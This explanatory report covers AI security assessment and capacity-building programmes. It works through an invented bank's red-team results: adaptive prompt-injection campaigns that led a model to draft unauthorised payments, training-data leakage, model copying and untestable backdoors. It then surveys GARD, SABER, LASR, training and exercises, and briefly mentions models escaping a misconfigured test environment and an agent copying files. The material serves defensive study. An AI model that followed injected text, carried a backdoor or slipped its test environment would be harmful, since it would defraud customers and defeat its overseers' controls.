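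| Model leaks training records | 10,000 planted records, 10,000 held back | Planted records flagged at a 0.1% false positive rate | At most 0.3% | 1.9% at first, 0.2% after retraining | Launch the retrained model |
| App developer copies the model | Surrogate trained on 10,000 answers | Share of the gap to the bank's model that it closes | At most 25% | 40% | Accept in writing, monitor usage |
| Downloaded model contains a backdoor | Search for triggers | Harmful behaviour found | None can show there is no backdoor | Nothing found | Limit permissions and monitor |

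Before the campaigns, a fixed list of injections had worked 1% of the time. At that rate, the formula for repeated tries gives about 83 successful campaigns out of 300, but the adaptive attackers succeeded in 141. The bank then changed the app so that ordinary code, not the model, writes the confirmation message. It also blocked payments to anyone the customer had not already approved in the bank's own app. In the second round, testers who knew about both changes still got the model to draft a payment to the stranger in 118 campaigns, but no money moved. Customers now have to take an extra step to pay someone new.

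The bank retrained the model with differential privacy to reduce the leak of training records. It could instead have left the records out of training and let the model look them up when needed, which would have removed this threat but made it more important to control access to the database.

In the copying test, the testers started the surrogate from the same open model the bank had downloaded, since anyone can get it. Like Liu and colleagues, they scored the surrogate on questions they had not used to query the victim. The surrogate closed 40% of the gap in scores between the open model and the bank's version. A senior manager accepted this risk because a copy would take some business from the bank but, judging by the leak test, would probably not expose customers' records.

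The bank cannot rule out a backdoor by testing, because a trigger that occurs in one prompt in a million would probably not appear in 100,000 tests. The bank therefore assumes that the model might start causing harm at any time. It gives the model access only to the logged-in customer's account, blocks its internet access and caps daily payments. It also sets an alert for payments from many customers to the same recent payee.

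The bank can test these limits without knowing the trigger. It temporarily replaces the model with a simple program that attempts every forbidden action, then checks that the surrounding system refuses each one. Because the limits do not cover bad financial advice, staff also review a sample of the model's answers.

### Reporting and retesting

The assessment report should include the exact versions of the model, filter and system prompt, what the testers knew, how many tries they made and what they did not test. "Four testers found no way to move money in three weeks" is more useful than "the system is secure", because it lets readers judge how hard the testers tried.

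After a fix, the testers should repeat the old attacks and invent new ones, in case the developers blocked only the wording in the report. The bank should report every run, because repeating a failed test without fixing anything can produce a misleading pass by chance. If the true success rate is 0.1%, a batch of 3,000 trials has about a 5% chance of containing no successful attacks, so a team that ran 14 batches would have about an even chance of getting at least one such batch.

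RAND lists evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, at every stage of an AI system's life. ETSI doesn't define "major" updates, so the bank needs its own rules for when to retest. If it fine-tunes, quantises or replaces the model, it repeats all the tests. If it changes the system prompt, the filter, a tool or a permission, it repeats the tests for the threats the change could affect. It does the same when it adds a source of text, because strangers might be able to write to that source. Cosmetic changes, such as a new colour scheme in the app, need no security test.

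Attackers can also improve while the system stays the same. The bank checks each monthly ATLAS update for techniques that apply to its system, retests when researchers publish a relevant attack, and repeats the full assessment every year even if nothing seems to have changed.

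## What do programmes that build AI security skills and tools involve?

The bank's assessment needed people who could attack a language model, test ordinary servers and recognise how criminals trick customers. An organisation without such people has to train its own staff, hire specialists, or use tools and testers that someone else has paid for. Programmes that help with this differ mainly in who pays, how long they last and what remains after they end.

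| Kind of programme | Example | Who pays | Length | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff training and courses | Training under ETSI's Principle 1 | The employer | Repeated regularly | Staff who can do their own jobs more safely |
| Government research programme | GARD | The US military | About four years | Testing tools and datasets |
| National laboratory | LASR | The UK government, with some company money | No fixed end | Research, doctoral students and new products |
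| Joint exercise | CISA's tabletop exercises | The organisers and participants | Hours | Contacts and an agreed procedure |

### What staff training has to cover

The first principle in ETSI's standard is about training, and four of its five provisions are requirements. An organisation's cybersecurity training must include AI security and be tailored to each person's role. The organisation must review the content regularly, for example when a substantial new threat emerges. All staff must keep up with AI-related threats, and the people who write the software must learn secure coding and system design for AI. The only recommendation is to share news of threats through several channels, such as bulletins and newsletters.

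These provisions set no minimum hours and require no exam. An auditor can check that a course exists and see who attended it, but a company could arguably comply by showing each department a different 20-minute video.

The US government's NICE Framework has a more detailed list of what people should know. The framework is NIST's catalogue of the tasks, knowledge and skills involved in cybersecurity work. Besides "work roles", which describe jobs, it has "competency areas", which describe what a learner can do. Prebil (2024) explains that a competency area can apply to many jobs. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) lists 70 knowledge statements and 20 skill statements in the AI Security competency area. This area covers understanding AI systems and using them securely, which is broader than protecting a model from attack.

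That list is still current. NIST's *Change Logs* give version 2.2.0, of 28 April 2026, as the latest, and that version did not revise AI Security. One sentence in NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) suggests that it did, but it appears to be left over from the previous edition. The new version added a work role for managing supply-chain risks in technology products, which would suit someone who vets downloaded models.

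NIST describes the AI Security area as foundational, and it does not say which statements a data scientist needs and which a manager needs. Employers have to work that out. One possible division, based on ETSI's duties and the failures that testers have found, is:

| Job | Should be able to | Practical test |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Record where training data came from, open downloaded models safely, and explain why good ordinary accuracy doesn't rule out a backdoor | Given a crawl log and a report that a website was hostile for a week, find the training runs that used its pages |
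| Security engineer | Trace which outsiders can put text in front of a model, limit what the model can do, and change an attack when it fails | Get a test agent past its filter, then make the harmful action impossible even when the filter fails |
| Manager | Set pass marks before testing, decide who may accept a risk, and judge how much a clean result proves | Given a report of 3,000 failed attacks, all in English, say what it leaves untested |

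Security engineers take the longest to train, because adaptive attacks are hard to learn from slides. University courses can spend more time on this training. For example, the University of Cagliari in Italy publishes the lectures and coding exercises from a machine-learning security course that covers evasion and poisoning attacks. Data scientists who already train models can start such exercises at once, but security engineers may need to learn some machine learning first.

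### GARD: four years of building defences and tests

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds early-stage research for the US military. Its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) dealt mainly with adversarial inputs. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) quotes DARPA official Matt Turek on such attacks, for example a sticker that makes a classifier mistake a tank for a school bus.

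DARPA paid companies and universities to work on its GARD programme. Intel (2020) announced that it would lead one team with the Georgia Institute of Technology, in a four-year effort costing several million dollars. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the whole programme in the 2024 fiscal year and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending.

The GARD programme set out to develop defences against broad categories of attack and a better way to test them. Defences at the time tended to stop only the attack their designers had in mind, and researchers often tested them in ways that had little to do with security. According to DARPA's *GARD*, researchers from IBM, MITRE, Google Research, the University of Chicago and Two Six Technologies produced four resources that anyone can use.

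The first is Armory, a virtual testbed. According to DARPA (2021), researchers can test a defence against known attacks in a realistic scenario, then change the scenario and see whether the defence still works. Armory relies on the second resource, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which the invented bank used on its fraud classifier. The toolbox existed before GARD, which paid to develop it further. The third is APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well printed patches fool object detectors outside the laboratory.

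The fourth is teaching material from Google Research. Learners practise breaking "test dummies", which are defences built on common ideas and already known to fail. This suits the subject well because breaking a dummy demonstrates a skill, and learners who wrongly conclude that a dummy is secure are making a mistake found in many published studies.

GARD's clearest achievement is a set of free tools that outlasted its funding. By March 2024, DARPA had passed some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which could adapt them for the rest of the military. Turek called the defences state of the art, but that only compares them with other defences, and DefenseScoop gives no figure for how much harder GARD's defences made military systems to fool. Scores on RobustBench show that the underlying problem is not solved.

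### SABER: building a team of attackers

DARPA's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to produce a red team. DARPA's *SABER* argues that researchers have mostly demonstrated poisoning, adversarial patches and model theft under controlled conditions, so the risks to AI on a battlefield remain "largely unknown". For example, a patch that works in good light at a fixed distance may fail on a dusty road, and an enemy who can jam a sensor may not need a patch.

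Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers had concentrated too much on the model, when an attacker could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the data pipeline or the communication links. The team will therefore combine attacks on models with physical tricks, conventional hacking and electronic warfare.

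DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes SABER as a single phase of 24 months. Bastian's plan divides it as follows:

1. For four months, the participants settle the plan and the experiments.
2. For nine months, they attack driverless ground vehicles in four exercises, improving their methods after each.
3. They repeat the process with drones.
4. They write up their tactics and procedures for others to use.

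The exercises take 18 months, three-quarters of the programme, and the last stage takes about two months. Partners include the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the Pentagon's office for operational testing.

SABER could be easier to judge than GARD because its early exercises are supposed to establish baseline measurements for both attackers and defenders. If the red team disables three vehicles in ten at first and six in ten by the fourth exercise, its methods have probably improved, provided the vehicles and their defences stayed the same. If the defenders are learning too, the organisers would need to test the original attacks against the final defences, and the new attacks against the original defences, to tell whose skill had changed.

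SABER has not published results. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems in February, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. If the participants have kept to Bastian's schedule since signing, they are now attacking ground vehicles and will move on to drones in 2027.

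### Britain's laboratory and institute

A permanent laboratory can keep people together and train their successors, whereas a research programme ends on a set date and its teams may then disperse. Britain announced its Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) at a NATO conference on 25 November 2024, with £8.2 million from the government's Integrated Security Fund, according to LASR (2024).

Several partners share the work. LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* explains that Oxford contributes researchers from five departments, who study subjects including supply chains and national preparedness. Queen's University Belfast works with companies to develop and demonstrate security technology. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science, does research for national security and brings in other universities, while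 Plexal, an innovation company, handles relations with industry. Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research* also lists the intelligence agency GCHQ and the NCSC as partners, and reports that the government hoped companies would invest too.

LASR also helps universities run doctoral programmes, but it had no places open in mid-2026. At that time it was inviting applications for work on AI supply chains, with a deadline of 16 July. An earlier call covered AI infrastructure.

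LASR's descriptions of itself list activities more than results. They do not cover how many doctoral students have finished, how many products customers have bought, or whether those products stopped any attacks. Two years is a short time for a doctorate, so the number of graduates would not mean much yet, but LASR could already count customers.

The UK's AI Security Institute is much larger. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, it had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government money by May 2026, while its American counterpart was to receive about $10 million for the year. The British sum is not a single year's budget. The institute spends much of its effort testing other organisations' models, and it has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to do so. It also does research with outside partners, including the study in which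 researchers planted backdoors with 250 documents.

An institute of this kind builds skills partly by giving its staff access to models that few outsiders can test. That experience is hard to get from a course. It stays inside the institute unless staff publish their methods or leave for other employers, and when they leave, the institute loses their skills.

### Exercises and information sharing

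In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented incident and decide what each of them would do. The US cybersecurity agency CISA held its first on AI security in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Virginia. More than 50 specialists from governments and companies spent four hours working through a simulated attack on an AI system. The company Scale AI hosted CISA's second exercise in San Francisco that September.

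CISA used what it learned to write the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. The playbook sets out what a company can voluntarily report about an attack or a weakness in an AI system, and how CISA passes the information on. Without an agreed procedure, a company's lawyers might spend days during an incident deciding what its engineers may tell a competitor.

An exercise can also reveal that nobody available has the authority to act. Suppose an agent with credentials for five services starts copying files. The security team may know it has to revoke all five sets, but discover during the exercise that three need approval from department managers who are asleep. The organisation can fix this with a telephone list and a change of permissions.

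Some "AI exercises" are about using AI for cyber defence rather than securing AI itself. *Army Hosts AI Cyber Exercise With Industry Leaders* (Jamison, 2026) describes a half-day event at the Pentagon in April 2026 with 14 senior executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They discussed how the US Army could use AI agents to defend its networks against an enemy's AI-driven attacks. People could attend an event like this and learn little about attacks on AI models, such as poisoning or prompt injection.

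Sharing information between exercises has produced at least one measurable result, the techniques that JPMorganChase, Lloyds and others helped add to MITRE's public catalogue. Companies that took no part can also test for these techniques. Governments also publish joint advice, such as IC3's *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems. It is marked TLP:CLEAR, so anyone may share it.

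Details of a recent attack often need a more restrictive marking because publishing them could help other attackers or identify the victim. Small companies outside the trusted groups therefore tend to get general advice but not early warnings.

### Places with few specialists

A country with no AI security researchers cannot copy LASR, which draws on universities and agencies that already existed. It first needs to find out what it lacks. Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre has long helped governments do this for conventional cybersecurity. Its reviewers consult a country's officials, companies, universities and others, then use a maturity model to place the country at one of five stages in areas such as education, law and technical standards. A country where a few enthusiasts teach security would be at an early stage for education, and the review would recommend what to do next.

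More than 80 countries have had such a review. As part of LASR, the centre is now studying how ready countries are to secure AI, according to the University of Oxford. This work is still research, and a review only identifies gaps, so countries still need funding for courses and staff.

Countries may also borrow methods from the AI Security Institute. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported that other governments were strongly interested in learning from the institute's work, and that Britain planned to publish best practice for model evaluation that July. The named partners, France, Germany and Canada, already have many specialists. A government with no specialists would find it harder to use an evaluation guide, because it would have nobody to run the tests.

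Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* describes a LASR scheme for small British companies that develop AI security products. Cisco and the government sponsor it, and the companies work with larger firms and researchers on problems such as monitoring AI in critical infrastructure. By contrast, a dental practice buying an AI receptionist needs a supplier that has already limited what the receptionist can do, and a short list of questions to ask first. ETSI's standard helps such customers by assigning most of the security work to developers and system operators.

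### How to tell whether a programme works

Programmes can easily count the people they train, but that measures only attendance. A better measure is what those people can do afterwards, and the most important is whether attackers succeed less often.

Conventional security training can have little effect on how people behave. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of an American healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course were no less likely to fall for the messages. Training shown to people who clicked on a simulated message reduced failures by only 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with an untrained group.

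No comparable trial of AI security training seems to exist. The phishing result is a reason to expect little from ETSI's requirement that all staff stay aware of threats, because that requirement resembles the annual course. The result is less relevant to teaching an engineer to restrict an agent's permissions, because the engineer has to remove a permission correctly only once, while an employee has to spot every phishing message.

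An employer could cheaply test whether such a course works. It could choose 30 of 60 engineers at random to take the course first, then give all 60 a test system with ten planted weaknesses that the teachers had not used as examples. If the trained engineers found six on average and the others four, the course probably taught them something. A second test six months later would show how much they remembered, and the other 30 engineers could take the course after that.

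Research programmes can use the same approach, as TrojAI did with its hidden test models. TrojAI measured tools rather than people, but a trainer could give learners a similar set of clean and backdoored models. Scores on such tests would also help organisations that hire testers judge how much to trust a team's report that it found no problems.

Counting successful attacks is harder, because companies do not notice all of them. Suppose a company suffers 20 successful prompt injections in a year and detects four. The next year, after training its staff, it suffers ten and detects eight. Its incident reports would show successful attacks doubling when they had actually halved. To avoid this, the company can have the same outside testers attack its systems before and after the training, without telling staff when. It should ask for new attacks the second time, or the result will partly measure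 whether staff fixed the weaknesses found in the first test.

Surveys can at least show whether organisations are able to act on what they know. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Twenty-five lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems and wanted guidance. Some engineers assumed that the popular libraries they used already protected models against attack.

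Those interviews took place before chatbots and agents were in wide use, and before many of today's free tools existed, so the share without tools has probably fallen. But organisations that have tools may not use them, so a new survey should measure separately how many know of each attack, how many tested for it in the past year, and how many changed anything as a result. If, for example, 90% know about data poisoning but only 15% have tested for it, another awareness course is unlikely to help much.

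### Specialist teams or existing staff?

SABER represents the case for specialists. Attacking a model well takes recent practice, because attacks and defences change within months. Ability also seems unevenly spread, judging by how much a few skilled contestants influenced the results of the public competition to hijack agents. A company that gives 50 security staff a two-day course may still have nobody who can break a well-defended agent.

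However, people without machine learning expertise can prevent many failures, such as the misconfigured test environment that let Anthropic's models out and probably the flaw that gave contractors an API key. At the invented bank, a fraud specialist found the weakness in the payment confirmations. Existing staff also know which systems matter and whom to call at night.

NIST's list gives this view some support. Of the 90 knowledge and skill statements in the AI Security area, NIST took 52 (58%) from its existing catalogue of cybersecurity work. Only 31 of the 70 knowledge statements and seven of the 20 skill statements are new. Counting statements is a crude measure, since one new skill might take longer to learn than ten old ones, but it suggests that a security engineer already has some of the knowledge and skills needed.

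Automated attack tools could weaken the case for large specialist teams, because a security engineer could run one, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, without being able to invent the attacks. But someone still has to decide what the simulated attacker can reach, notice when the automatic grader is wrong, and think of attacks the tool doesn't try.

An organisation that only uses models should train its existing staff first. They can limit permissions, control access and keep logs all year round, and the organisation can hire specialists for a few weeks before a launch. Without that groundwork, the specialists will spend their costly time finding faults that an ordinary engineer could have fixed. A company that trains frontier models needs a permanent team because it faces unpublished attacks, and because its testers need access to weights and training data that it would not want to give a contractor.

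A permanent team can lead other engineers to treat security as somebody else's job. Rotating engineers through the team for a few months at a time would spread the skill and bring in people who know how the products work. The team would still be testing its own employer's models, so it could not replace the independent testers that ETSI recommends.
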